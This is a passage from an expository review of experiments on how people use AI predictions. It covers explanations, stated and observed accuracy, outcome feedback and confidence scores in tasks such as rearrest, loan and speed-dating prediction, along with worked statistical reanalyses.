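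Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two reasons why people were worse at correcting the model's mistakes when they could see its formula. One was anchoring. In the first two experiments, people gave their final estimate with their own guess of the model's prediction still on the screen. Those who could see the formula had guessed a high number, which may have anchored them. But the fourth experiment dropped the guessing, and people who saw the formula still did worse, so anchoring on the guess can't be the whole explanation.

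The researchers also suggest that the weights cause information overload, distracting people from the apartment itself. The warning supports this, since it drew attention to the layout and removed the disadvantage. People who saw all eight weights also made the largest errors on ordinary apartments in the first two experiments. However, the fourth experiment used only the two-input formula, so people had just two weights to read.

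Seeing the calculation may instead have made the price look justified. Anyone who checks the sum will find that three bathrooms at $350,000 each, plus an amount for size, add up to the predicted price. To find the flaw, a reader has to notice that the formula leaves out bedrooms. A warning about the bedrooms would help whether readers were overloaded or wrongly reassured, so the fourth experiment can't distinguish between the two.

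### Explanations of rearrest predictions

Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, tested explanations on 300 Mechanical Turk workers. Half predicted whether defendants in the COMPAS data would reoffend within two years, and half judged whether people in US census data had a high income. For each task, 50 people saw no AI prediction, 50 saw a yes-or-no prediction, and 50 saw a prediction with an explanation. Everyone judged 50 cases and learned the right answer after each.

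The explanation was a short rule listing the facts that were enough to produce the prediction. For example, if the rule was "under 25" and "more than three prior offences", the model would still predict reoffending even if the defendant's other details changed.

On the income task, where the AI was right 84 percent of the time, seeing its predictions made people more accurate. Adding the rule made no further significant difference (p = 0.28). On the reoffending task, the AI was right 69 percent of the time and unaided people 63.7 percent. Neither the predictions alone nor the predictions with the rule changed people's accuracy significantly.

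The reoffending result is weaker evidence that explanations don't help than it looks. Someone who copied every prediction would have gained only about 5.5 points of accuracy. The difference between two groups has a standard error of about 1.8 points, given 50 people in each group and the spread in accuracy that Alufaisan and colleagues report for unaided people. The experiment could therefore easily have missed a benefit from explanations equal to a third or even half of the possible gain.

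There was no sign of such a gain in how many people beat the AI, though. When predicting reoffending, 10 of the 50 people who saw only the AI's predictions were more accurate than the AI on the cases they judged, compared with 3 of the 50 who also saw explanations. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7 percent of the time.

Participants agreed with the AI more often when it was right, and Alufaisan and colleagues took this as a sign that people partly recognised its mistakes. But, as in the Grgić-Hlača study, this pattern can appear even if people ignore the AI. Someone who is right 64 percent of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, will agree with 64 percent of its correct predictions and 36 percent of its incorrect ones. Explanations did not significantly change how often people agreed with the AI, whether it was right or wrong.

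Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, compared four common types of explanation on predictions of reoffending and of forest cover. They tested whether each type helped people understand the model, recognise when it was uncertain, and trust it more when it deserved more trust. The effects depended heavily on how much people knew about the subject. When they knew little, many of the explanations had none of these benefits.

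Letting people change the model's inputs might work better than giving them a fixed explanation. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) let people change a defendant's age, record or other details and see how the prediction changed. They tested this on pretrial records from the same source Green and Chen had used, on the COMPAS data, and on a third task in which people guessed someone's profession from a short biography. Each task had 1,296 participants in six conditions. Every participant judged ten cases like those in the model's training data and ten unlike them.

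For the two criminal justice tasks, the researchers trained the models only on older defendants but also applied them to defendants under 25 or 26, so the scores for these younger defendants were likely to be faulty. In the biography task, the unfamiliar cases were short texts. The next table shows the accuracy of people and models working separately. The criminal justice tasks had equal numbers of each outcome.

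| Percent correct | People alone | Model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrial violations, older defendants | 60.9 | 68.4 |
| Pretrial violations, younger defendants | 55.9 | 55.0 |
| Reoffending, older defendants | 60.0 | 65.5 |
| Reoffending, younger defendants | 54.5 | 56.1 |
| Profession, longer biographies | 63.5 | 84.1 |
| Profession, shorter biographies | 68.4 | 76.6 |

The models did little better than chance on younger defendants, so a reviewer who could detect this would have had good reason to ignore the models' predictions for them. But people were no more accurate than the models on those cases, and knowing that a score is unreliable doesn't give a reviewer a better estimate.

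None of the six conditions changed accuracy significantly in either criminal justice task. On pretrial violations by younger defendants, people who saw predictions agreed with wrong ones more often than people who had no help. Their accuracy hardly changed, so they must have agreed with more of the correct ones too. The interactive screen did not significantly reduce agreement with wrong predictions compared with a fixed display of which facts raised or lowered the risk. Every condition that showed a prediction also explained it, so the experiment can't show how people respond to a prediction without an explanation.

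In the pretrial task, participants agreed with wrong predictions less often when the defendants were young. The same difference appeared among people who had never seen an AI prediction, so people and the model probably disagreed more about young defendants. Liu and colleagues suggest that people may be better at recognising an AI's mistakes on unfamiliar cases, but that can't explain the difference among people who saw no predictions.

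People found the interactive version more useful in both criminal justice tasks, but it did not make them more accurate. It may also have misdirected their attention. In the pretrial task, people who had used it named age and type of offence more often among the facts that had most influenced them, and prior convictions less often. In the COMPAS task, they named race and sex more often.

### Biased loan and job predictions

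An explanation may be better suited to exposing bias than ordinary error, since it can reveal that a model is using gender or race. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) tested this with small loans and 350 people from Prolific. To represent a history of discrimination, they assigned genders to the borrowers in real loan records so that 60 percent of men but only 40 percent of women had repaid on time. One model used gender directly. Another used the borrower's college as a proxy, or stand-in, for gender, since some were women's colleges.

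Each participant judged ten applicants with the help of one of the models. Some also saw a bar chart of how much each fact had counted for or against the applicant. Everyone then read that the model had approved women at about 65 percent of the rate for men, below the 80 percent that US guidance treats as a warning sign. Some participants in the college groups also learned which colleges had mostly female students. All participants then judged ten more applicants.

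| | Model used gender | Model used college |
|---|---|---|
| Chart alone: people noticed the unfairness | More often | No significant change |
| Chart alone: approval of women relative to men | Fell | Fell |
| Chart, after learning of the bias: approval of women relative to men | No significant change | Rose |
| Chart and disclosure, compared with neither: approval of women relative to men | No significant change | No significant change |

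In the first column, the chart helped people see that the model was treating women unfairly, yet they approved fewer women than people who had no chart. Disclosing the bias partly reversed this effect, but people who had both the chart and the disclosure were no fairer than people who had neither. Without the chart, disclosure had no significant effect on fairness in either case.

The effect of disclosing the bias is uncertain because everyone read some version of the disclosure before judging the second set of applicants. Practice could account for part of the change, as could the survey question about fairness between genders that everyone had just answered. The harm from the chart alone is better established, since Goyal and colleagues assigned people to see it or not and measured its effect before anyone read about the bias.

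The chart also made people more accurate, which shows that this task is very different from spotting wrong predictions. Women in the altered records repaid late more often, so a model that marked them down was often correct by those records. People therefore became more accurate and less fair largely through the same change in behaviour. A reviewer who wanted to correct the discrimination would have had to accept some predictions that were errors according to the records. When people in the college groups approved more women after the disclosure, their accuracy fell by about a point.

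In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) had people judge guesses about someone's occupation that an AI had made from a short biography. The explanations highlighted the words behind each guess. According to Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, people overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often when the highlighted words concerned gender than when they concerned the job. But these extra overrides were no more accurate.

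People seem to have treated a gendered word as a sign that the whole prediction was suspect. It is reasonable to object to a model that uses such words, but a prediction made for a bad reason can still be right. A prediction can also be biased when every highlighted word looks relevant to the job. Schoeffer and colleagues found that explanations that highlighted job-relevant words led people to rely on the AI in a way that reinforced errors that matched stereotypes.

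Newer evidence from parole decisions doesn't show that explanations help people with wrong predictions either. Daish and colleagues could not establish that explanations of an AI's fairness reduced automation bias. People who saw the explanations behaved more fairly, but the researchers acknowledge that they don't know why, because they had balanced the explanations and recommendations so that the explanations alone could not help anyone decide. The unequal numbers of decisions may account for some of the improvement.

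### What people take an explanation to mean

An explanation can also make a model seem thorough and competent, so people may scrutinize its predictions less. Some of the loan participants wrote comments that fit this, including one who reasoned that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". Others adopted the pattern in the model's weights as their own judgment. They judged colleges by whether they had heard of them when they had no chart, but described women's colleges as bad and mixed colleges as good when they had one, as the weights implied.

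The other experiments support this idea less. In the first apartment experiment, people who saw the two-input formula were a quarter of a point more confident in the model, on a five-point scale, than people who saw only the eight-input model's predictions. They did not follow its ordinary predictions more closely, and the difference in confidence disappeared in the second experiment. Alufaisan and colleagues found that explanations raised neither people's confidence nor their tendency to follow the AI. Explanations may reassure people mainly when they offer a story that people already find plausible, which may be more likely with colleges because many people have views about them.

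A more basic limitation is that most of these explanations describe the model and give the reader no way to check the prediction. A chart may show that six prior arrests raised a defendant's risk by 15 points, but not whether 15 points is the right amount or whether the defendant will reoffend. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) concludes that explanations rarely enable people working with an AI to outperform both the AI alone and people without it.

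People who can't check a reason against evidence may compare it with their intuition instead. Liu and colleagues asked 15 people to think aloud while they used the pretrial model. One rejected a prediction because the model had treated a drug charge as making a violation more likely, and the participant thought drug offences were minor. Another objected that a violent charge had lowered the predicted risk. Both patterns came from the records, but the participants judged them by intuition alone. Reviewers who judge predictions by how familiar the reasons seem will reject some sound ones and accept some faulty ones.

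### Where explanations have helped

Explanations sometimes improve decisions. Nitsche, Kühl and Vössing note that some experiments report better performance with explanations, while others report negligible effects. Goyal and colleagues cite work in which explanations helped people answer trivia questions. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments, one on detecting deceptive text and the other on judging whether a text was positive or negative. It found that all three types of explanation in the first experiment reliably helped people detect deception, and that the value of explanations differed substantially between the two tasks.

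Better decisions don't necessarily mean that people found more of the AI's errors. When the answer is yes or no,

accuracy = *a* × *c* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *w*)

where *a* is the share of the AI's predictions that are right, *c* is the share of those that people accept, and *w* is the share of wrong predictions that they accept. Suppose an explanation makes people accept 10 percent more of all predictions, so that *c* and *w* both rise by 10 points. Their discrimination between good and bad advice has not changed, but their accuracy changes by 10 × (2*a* − 1) points.

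| Share of AI predictions that are right | Change in people's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 87 percent | +7.4 points |
| 69 percent | +3.8 points |
| 55 percent | +1.0 point |

The first row is close to the AI's accuracy in the earlier studies of deceptive reviews that Liu and colleagues summarise. Unaided people in those studies were right only about 51 percent of the time, so explanations could help a great deal just by leading people to defer to the AI. People may also have learned from the explanations what to look for, but higher average accuracy doesn't establish that. Models that predict rearrest are much less accurate, so deferring to them helps less and recognising their errors matters more.

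The best argument for explaining risk scores is that explanations could help reviewers catch errors they can check, such as the clerk's entry of eleven prior arrests for a man who has one. An explanation that lists "eleven prior arrests" as the main reason for the score would show the reviewer which fact to compare with the file. None of the experiments on rearrest described here planted an error of this kind, so their poor results don't count against using explanations this way.

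Explanations might also help the people who build and audit a model more than those who review its predictions one at a time. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues saw from their model's formula that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they designed the odd apartments to exploit this. Their participants saw the same formula, but they were looking at one apartment at a time and had no reason to search for cases where it would fail.

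## Stated accuracy, observed accuracy and outcome feedback

Developers and auditors often summarise a model's performance as one number, such as "80 percent accurate". Reviewers who learn how some cases turned out may also form their own view of the model. Both kinds of information affect how often people follow a model, but nobody can tell from a single number which predictions to reject.

### Accuracy claims about a speed-dating model

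Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,994 Mechanical Turk workers to predict the outcomes of 40 real speed dates. For each date, participants read basic facts about both people, what one of them valued in a partner and how that person had rated the other. They predicted whether that person would want a second date, then saw a model's yes-or-no prediction and could change their answer.

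Some participants read that the model had been right for 60, 70, 90 or 95 percent of people in an earlier test, while others read nothing about its accuracy. The claims were true because Yin and colleagues had built four models with these accuracies, all of which made the same predictions for the 40 dates. After 20 dates, participants learned their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was always 80 percent. They never learned which predictions had been right.

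Before this feedback, people followed the model more often if they had read that it was 90 or 95 percent accurate than if they had read a lower figure or none. The next table shows how much of the variation between participants the stated accuracy explained. "Agreement" is the share of final answers that matched the model's. "Switching" is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed to the model's answer.

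| Variation explained by the claim | Before feedback | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 3.6 percent | 0.7 percent |
| Switching | 6.1 percent | 1.4 percent |

The model's stated accuracy explained little of the variation at the start. That share fell by about four fifths once people had seen its record, but the effect was still statistically significant.

Yin and colleagues ran two more experiments to see whether the effect of stated accuracy depended on the model's record. In one, 757 people read that the model was 60 or 90 percent accurate, then learned that it had got either 11 or all 20 of the first 20 dates right. People who had read the higher figure still followed the model more after a perfect record, but the claim had no significant effect after the poor one. The other experiment had 1,042 participants and used claims that were further apart, at 50 and 90 percent. There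 the claim still mattered after the poor record, so a poor record seems to weaken a claim's effect without eliminating it.

In the last experiment, everyone saw the same predictions for the second 20 dates, and people followed them more if the model had done better on the first 20. About 80 percent of these predictions were right, so people who had seen the model do badly earlier were more reluctant to follow it even though it was now fairly accurate.

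In the first experiment, agreement with the model rose after the feedback in every group, even among people who had read that the model was 95 percent accurate and then learned that it had been right only 80 percent of the time. People therefore can't have been judging the model mainly by whether it matched its stated accuracy. Yin and colleagues think people compared the model's accuracy with their own, since only 68 of the 1,994 participants had been at least as accurate as the model. They recommend that people make their own predictions before using a model, so that they learn how good they are at the task.

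All these results concern how often people followed the model, whether or not it was right. They show that an accuracy figure can change how readily people accept advice in general, but not whether it helps them tell good advice from bad.

### A 75 percent claim about loan decisions

People might underuse accuracy figures because they don't understand percentages. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) tested this with 281 people from Prolific. Each participant accepted or rejected ten loan applications, each listing 12 facts such as income and loan amount. After each decision, they saw an AI system's recommendation and could change their decision. The system was right about seven of the ten applications, and participants earned 10 pence for each correct decision.

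| What people saw | Participants | Final decisions that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 87 | 54 percent |
| Recommendation and "75 percent" accuracy | 92 | 55 percent |
| Recommendation, accuracy and an analogy | 102 | 48 percent |

The analogies likened the system's reliability to that of a five-day weather forecast, the punctuality of French trains or the AstraZeneca vaccine's protection against covid. Neither the accuracy figure nor the analogies significantly changed how often people agreed with the system or switched to its answer. They also didn't make people better at accepting correct advice when they had been wrong, or at keeping a correct answer when the advice was wrong.

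Analogies made the final decisions less accurate. He et al. suggest that the analogies reminded people that the system could fail, which made relying on it feel riskier. In a follow-up with 248 people, the choice of analogy made no difference. Everyone saw an accuracy figure, so the follow-up can't show whether the figure itself had an effect.

The result for the 75 percent figure is consistent with the speed-dating experiment, where claims of 60 and 70 percent accuracy had about the same effect as no claim. According to He and colleagues' summary of that experiment, even claims of 90 and 95 percent accuracy raised agreement only from about 75 to 80 percent.

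In contrast, an earlier study, *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), found that any statement of accuracy increased people's trust in a model that helped them detect deception. Even a claim of 50 percent accuracy, no better than a coin toss, increased trust. That effect almost disappeared when the researchers also explained the 50 percent figure as a frequency. Unaided people barely beat chance at this kind of task, so participants may have been unusually willing to defer to the model when given any accuracy figure.

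He and colleagues' totals also show roughly how well people told good advice from bad. On average, participants made about 4.8 mistakes in ten decisions, about half from agreeing with a wrong recommendation and half from rejecting a right one. Each person saw three wrong recommendations and seven right ones, so their final decisions matched nearly 80 percent of the wrong recommendations but only about 65 percent of the right ones.

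He and his colleagues had deliberately included hard applications, and the 20 people in a pilot without advice were right only 43 percent of the time. A wrong recommendation would therefore often have matched what people already thought, so the result doesn't mean that they preferred bad advice.

He and colleagues suspect that people relied too little on the system because they overestimated their own ability. This is plausible, but they did not ask participants to estimate their own accuracy.

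### Why one figure cannot locate the errors

If a model that makes yes-or-no predictions is 80 percent accurate, it will be wrong in about 20 of 100 typical cases, but a reviewer cannot tell from the accuracy figure which ones. A reviewer who reverses 20 predictions at random will, on average, reverse 16 right ones and four wrong ones, lowering accuracy from 80 to 68 percent.

Rejecting a prediction helps only when the prediction is more likely to be wrong than right. If one in five predictions is wrong, the reviewer needs a clue that is more than four times as common among wrong predictions as among right ones. For example, suppose 20 of 100 predictions are wrong and half of those 20 involve an odd-looking record. The clue is useful only if fewer than ten of the 80 right predictions involve one too.

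A reviewer with no such clue should use the accuracy figure to decide whether to follow the model always or never. Suppose a person is right 65 percent of the time and makes mistakes unrelated to the model's. A model with 80 percent accuracy is right in 68 percent of their disagreements, so the person should always switch to its answer. A model with 60 percent accuracy is right in only 45 percent of them, so the person should never switch. Switching in only some disagreements, with no clue about which to choose, is less accurate than the better of these two policies.

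A stated accuracy figure can also mislead people about how well a model predicts. When an outcome is as rare as violent rearrest, a model that always predicts "no" will have high accuracy without distinguishing higher-risk people from lower-risk ones. An average can also hide poor performance for some groups. Liu and colleagues' pretrial model did much worse on younger defendants than on older ones, so someone who saw only its accuracy for older defendants would trust it too much for a 20-year-old.

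### How many outcomes it takes to judge a model

People who learn outcomes can check a model's stated accuracy, but they usually see too few outcomes to tell a fairly good model from a mediocre one. Over 20 cases, a model with 70 percent accuracy will be right 14 times on average, and one with 80 percent accuracy 16 times. By chance, though, the weaker model will get at least 16 right about 24 percent of the time, and the stronger one will get 14 or fewer right about 20 percent of the time.

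The next table is for a hypothetical observer who knows the model's accuracy is either 70 or 80 percent, considers both equally likely at first and picks whichever fits the outcomes better.

| Outcomes seen | Average number right at 70 percent | Average number right at 80 percent | Chance of picking the wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 16 | 30 percent |
| 40 | 28 | 32 | 23 percent |
| 100 | 70 | 80 | 12 percent |
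| 200 | 140 | 160 | 5 percent |

A researcher planning a standard statistical test would calculate the number of outcomes needed, *n*, as

*n* = ((1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) ÷ 0.1)² ≈ 152

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. The square roots measure how much individual outcomes vary at each level of accuracy, and 0.1 is the difference between the two levels.

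Participants saw far fewer than 200 outcomes. Yin and colleagues summarised 20, while Fogliato and colleagues showed 14, Green and Chen 40, and Dressel and Farid 50. A court reviewer who learned one outcome a week would need nearly four years to reach 200. The reviewer would also never learn whether a detained defendant would have complied if released, so the outcomes would come mostly from people the court considered safe to release.

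Large differences between stated and observed accuracy are much easier to detect. A model with 90 percent accuracy would get 11 or fewer of 20 cases right in only about one of every 17,000 sets of 20, so the participants who gave little weight to a 90 percent claim after seeing such a record were sensible.

A perfect record should have discredited the 60 percent claim just as thoroughly, because a model that was 60 percent accurate would get all 20 right only about once in 27,000 tries. Yet people who had read that claim still followed the model less than people who had read the 90 percent claim. Participants may have stopped believing a high claim more readily than a low one. This is less certain because a 90 percent claim kept some influence after a poor record in the third experiment.

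Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, used the speed-dating task again and added a confidence score to each prediction. Stated and observed accuracy both generally influenced people's willingness to follow the model more than the confidence scores did. Observed accuracy had an especially large effect, and Rechkemmer and Yin warn that people may rely on it too much when it comes from only a few cases. Accuracy also mattered more than explanations in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), where none of the explanations raised trust in a less accurate classifier above trust in a more accurate one.

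The form of feedback may matter too. Seeing each outcome made people's predictions worse in Green and Chen's bail and lending tasks, partly by making the predictions more extreme. Yin and colleagues instead gave people one summary of their own record and the model's, so people could compare the two without learning the best answer in each case.

### Agreement as a substitute for outcomes

People who don't see outcomes can still notice whether a model agrees with them. Lu and Yin's *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (2021) reports three randomised experiments in which people relied more on a model if it agreed with them in cases where they felt sure of the answer. Under this agreement heuristic, people treat agreement as evidence of accuracy. The effect also depended on how confident people were when they disagreed with the model, and it changed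 once they received information about the model's overall performance.

The shortcut makes sense if people are usually right when they feel sure. If a person and a model make unrelated mistakes on yes-or-no questions,

agreement = *h* × *a* + (1 − *h*) × (1 − *a*)

where *h* is the person's accuracy in those cases and *a* is the model's.

| Person's accuracy when sure | Agreement with a 70 percent model | Agreement with an 80 percent model |
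|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 66 percent | 74 percent |
| 60 percent | 54 percent | 56 percent |

In the first row, agreement differs by eight points between the models, which a person might notice after many cases. In the second row it differs by only two points, so agreement barely helps a person tell which model is better. Laypeople predict rearrest with about 62 percent accuracy. They may do better when they feel sure, but in Green and Chen's first bail experiment the more confident participants earned less than the others.

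Agreement is even more misleading when people and the model make the same mistakes. For example, a reviewer might be right in 60 of 100 cases, and two models might each be right in 80. One model is wrong only in cases the reviewer also gets wrong, while the other is wrong only in cases the reviewer gets right.

| Number of cases | Model with similar mistakes | Model with different mistakes |
|---|---|---|
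| Both right | 60 | 40 |
| Only the model right | 20 | 40 |
| Only the reviewer right | 0 | 20 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 0 |
| Reviewer and model agree | 80 | 40 |

The models are equally accurate, but the first agrees with the reviewer twice as often, so it would seem much better. The reviewer can't catch the first model's mistakes, because the reviewer makes all of them too. The reviewer is right in all 20 cases where the second model is wrong, but also disagrees with that model in 40 cases where it is right, and would need some way to tell the two kinds of disagreement apart.

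In *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022), Grgić-Hlača and colleagues tested how people respond to models whose errors resemble or differ from human ones. People considered the more similar models more accurate and were more likely to accept advice from these models when it contradicted their own answer. But advice from the less similar models contradicted people's answers more often, so it led people to change more answers overall.

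Accepting contradictory advice more readily from a similar model can be reasonable. In the example above, the similar model is right in all 20 disagreements, while the other is right in 40 of 60. The danger arises when the reviewer and the model agree, because the reviewer has no reason to recheck a prediction that matches their own. Participants in the study by He and colleagues probably accepted many wrong loan recommendations this way.

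### Repeated exposure

A person's response to a model may change as they use it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. Their paper proposes a way to measure them and tests it in simulations, without new experiments on people. It divides the effect of having an algorithm's help into two parts:

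total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

The immediate effect is what happens when someone first gets the algorithm's help. The habituation effect is the difference, at the same point in time, between someone who has had that help all along and someone who is just getting it. Suppose new users of a risk score are 5 points more accurate than people who have never had it, but experienced users are only 2 points more accurate. The habituation effect is then −3 points, perhaps because experienced users have stopped reading the files.

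Wang and Baiocchi also define a skilling effect, which compares people who have just lost the algorithm's help with people who never had it. Green and Chen made a similar comparison and found that people in the answer-first condition made better initial predictions than people who never saw a score.

To measure all these effects, Wang and Baiocchi recommend randomly assigning some decision-makers to have the algorithm throughout, some never to have it, and others to gain or lose it at different times. They show that a common alternative, randomly showing or hiding the advice for each decision, gives biased estimates if exposure to the algorithm changes people's behaviour. For example, a reviewer who has come to depend on a score may do worse on the cases without it, which would make the score look more useful than it is.

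In Yin and colleagues' first experiment, all ten groups received feedback halfway through, so the rise in agreement afterwards could partly reflect growing familiarity with the model. Comparisons between groups with different stated or observed accuracy don't have this problem, because every group had the same amount of exposure to the model.

Wang and Baiocchi cite studies in which an algorithm's early mistakes made people sceptical of it later. Runs of mistakes had no such effect on predictions of reoffending in experiments by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues and by Fogliato and colleagues, but neither experiment was a strong test. In a field experiment with a judge who made pretrial release decisions, Imai and colleagues found no effect of earlier cases on later ones, but acknowledged that their test may have been too weak to detect one.

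## Confidence scores for individual predictions

A confidence score is a model's estimate of the probability that a particular prediction is right, whereas an accuracy figure describes a whole set of predictions. Suppose two models are each right in 80 of 100 cases. One gives every prediction a confidence score of 80 percent, and the other gives half its predictions 95 percent and the rest 65 percent. If both models' scores are well calibrated, 35 percent of the second model's less confident predictions will be wrong, compared with 5 percent of its more confident ones, so only the second model's scores show a reviewer which predictions are more doubtful.

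### What confidence adds to a risk score

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, define confidence as the model's probability for the likelier outcome. With two possible outcomes and a predicted risk *p*,

confidence = the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*

| Risk score | Prediction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | No | 90 percent |
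| 30 percent | No | 70 percent |
| 50 percent | Either | 50 percent |
| 80 percent | Yes | 80 percent |

A confidence score adds information only for people who have seen just a "yes" or "no" prediction, like the participants in the study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues. Someone who already knows that a defendant's risk is 30 percent learns nothing new from being told that the model is 70 percent confident the defendant will comply. A risk of 50 percent is the least certain prediction a model can make, but that is no reason to distrust the score if the model is calibrated.

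A risk score doesn't show how firmly the data support it. Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023), in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, distinguish uncertainty in the data, which no model can remove, from uncertainty about the model itself. A score of 30 percent might be based on 1,000 similar defendants or only ten. Chance alone would typically put the score about 1.4 percentage points from the true rate with 1,000 defendants and about 14.5 points with ten.

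This should affect how much weight readers give their own estimates. The reader in the earlier example thinks the risk is 50 percent, and their estimates are typically 20 points off. If sample size is the only source of error in the score, the best combined estimate is still about 30 percent when the score comes from 1,000 cases, but about 37 percent when it comes from ten.

A model can also be unreliable on unfamiliar inputs without its probabilities showing this. Liu and colleagues' models, for example, did little better than chance on defendants younger than those in the training data. A person's score can also depend on which model is used. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* describes two college admissions models that had the same inputs and similar accuracy but were trained on slightly different past data. More than 70 percent of applicants fell in a different tenth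 of the ranking under one model than under the other, and an admissions officer who saw only one score could not have known this.

### Following confidence without becoming more accurate

Zhang and colleagues asked 72 Mechanical Turk workers to predict whether people in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Each profile listed eight characteristics, such as age and occupation, along with the share of people with each characteristic who earned that much. Participants practised on 20 profiles, then judged 40 more. For each one, they made a prediction, saw information from the AI and chose between their own answer and the AI's. They then learned the correct answer. Participants earned 5 cents for each correct answer and lost 2 cents for each wrong one.

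The experiment had eight conditions, each with nine people. Participants either saw confidence scores or didn't, and either saw the AI's prediction or had to decide whether to accept it without seeing it. The AI either used all eight facts or ignored marital status, which participants knew. The scores were well calibrated, and Zhang and colleagues worded them as frequencies, such as "correct 8 times out of 10" for similar people. They also chose equal numbers of cases from five bands of confidence between 50 and 100 percent, so low-confidence predictions were more common than usual.

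People who saw no confidence scores chose the AI's answer about equally often whatever its confidence. People who saw the scores chose it much more often when confidence was above 80 percent, and seemingly less often when it was below 60 percent. The pattern was the same whether or not they saw the AI's prediction. Knowing that the AI ignored marital status did not significantly change how often people chose its answer.

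Despite this, confidence scores did not make people significantly more accurate. Participants' own predictions were right 65 percent of the time, and the AI's were right 75 percent of the time. Participants were less accurate than the AI in every confidence band. The gap was smaller where the AI was unsure, but the profiles that were hard for the AI were also hard for participants, so overriding it was not a good general policy in any band.

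Confidence scores could still have helped by persuading people to accept more of the AI's best predictions, but people already agreed with most of those. Suppose they disagreed with 15 percent of the 16 predictions above 80 percent confidence. If they switched to the AI's answer in an extra 30 percent of those disagreements, fewer than one answer in 40 would change, and accuracy would rise by at most 1.8 points. With 36 people in each half, the difference between the halves has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a gain of that size.

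### Confidence against accuracy

The speed-dating experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin seems to contradict this result, because confidence had little effect on whether people followed the model. The experiment had 1,224 participants and crossed three factors. The model's confidence was always between 50 and 80 percent or always between 80 and 100, its stated accuracy was 60 or 90 percent, and it was right for 11 or 19 of the first 20 dates.

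The next table shows the effects on the second 20 dates, after participants had learned the model's record. Each number is the difference between the high and low levels, in standard deviations.

| | Confidence | Stated accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that predictions were right | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Agreement with the model | No clear effect | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Switching after disagreement | No clear effect | 0.19 | 0.75 |
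| Reported trust | No clear effect | 0.10, uncertain | 0.77 |

Rechkemmer and Yin acknowledge that anchoring may partly explain even the effect of confidence scores on people's beliefs about a prediction's accuracy. Participants saw a confidence score between 0 and 1 and soon afterwards estimated the prediction's accuracy on the same scale.

The two experiments also tested different things. Participants in the census task saw confidence vary from case to case and could compare predictions. In the speed-dating task, each person saw only high scores or only low ones, so the experiment could test whether people rely more on a generally confident model, but not whether they pick out its more confident predictions. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest another reason, that people treat accuracy as a fact and confidence as only an estimate.

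Many participants had good reason to judge the confidence scores against the model's record. A model that was right for 11 of 20 dates while reporting at least 80 percent confidence each time was badly overconfident, and one that was right for 19 of 20 while never reporting more than 80 percent was underconfident. Rechkemmer and Yin found some interactions, but none between confidence and the observed record. People apparently believed high scores more than low ones without adjusting much for how the model had performed.

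### When confidence is miscalibrated

Suppose a reviewer is right in 70 percent of cases, makes mistakes unrelated to the model's, and follows the model whenever its confidence is above 70 percent. The table shows how many of 100 cases the reviewer gets right.

| Model's true accuracy | Confidence it reports | Whose answer the reviewer uses | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 60 percent | Reviewer's | 70 |
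| 60 percent | 80 percent | Model's | 60 |
| 80 percent | 80 percent | Model's | 80 |
| 80 percent | 60 percent | Reviewer's | 70 |

Either kind of miscalibration costs ten right answers, although the reviewer's rule is sensible and the model's predictions are unchanged.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with photographs of three US cities, a task unrelated to credit or crime. People guessed the city, saw an AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their guess. The AI's accuracy was fixed at 70 percent, but its average confidence was 60, 70 or 80 percent. In the first experiment, 126 people practised on ten photos without feedback, then judged 30 more. In the second, another 126 were also told during practice which answers were right and whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated.

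| Average confidence reported | 60 percent | 70 percent | 80 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption of advice, no help | 40 percent | 57 percent | 70 percent |
| Gain in accuracy, no help | 6.5 points | 11.9 points | 7.2 points |
| Adoption of advice, with help | 45 percent | 59 percent | 46 percent |
| Gain in accuracy, with help | 7.0 points | 12.5 points | 8.0 points |

Without help, only about a quarter of the people using an underconfident or overconfident AI noticed the problem, and most thought its confidence was about right. They rejected more correct advice when the AI was underconfident and accepted more wrong advice when it was overconfident.

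With help, about three quarters of participants recognised the problem with the AI's confidence scores, but their decisions did not improve significantly. If an AI's confidence is consistently 10 points too high, people can correct for it by subtracting 10 points. Participants instead came to distrust the AI's predictions too, although these were as accurate as before. They accepted less of the overconfident AI's wrong advice, but they also rejected more of its correct advice.

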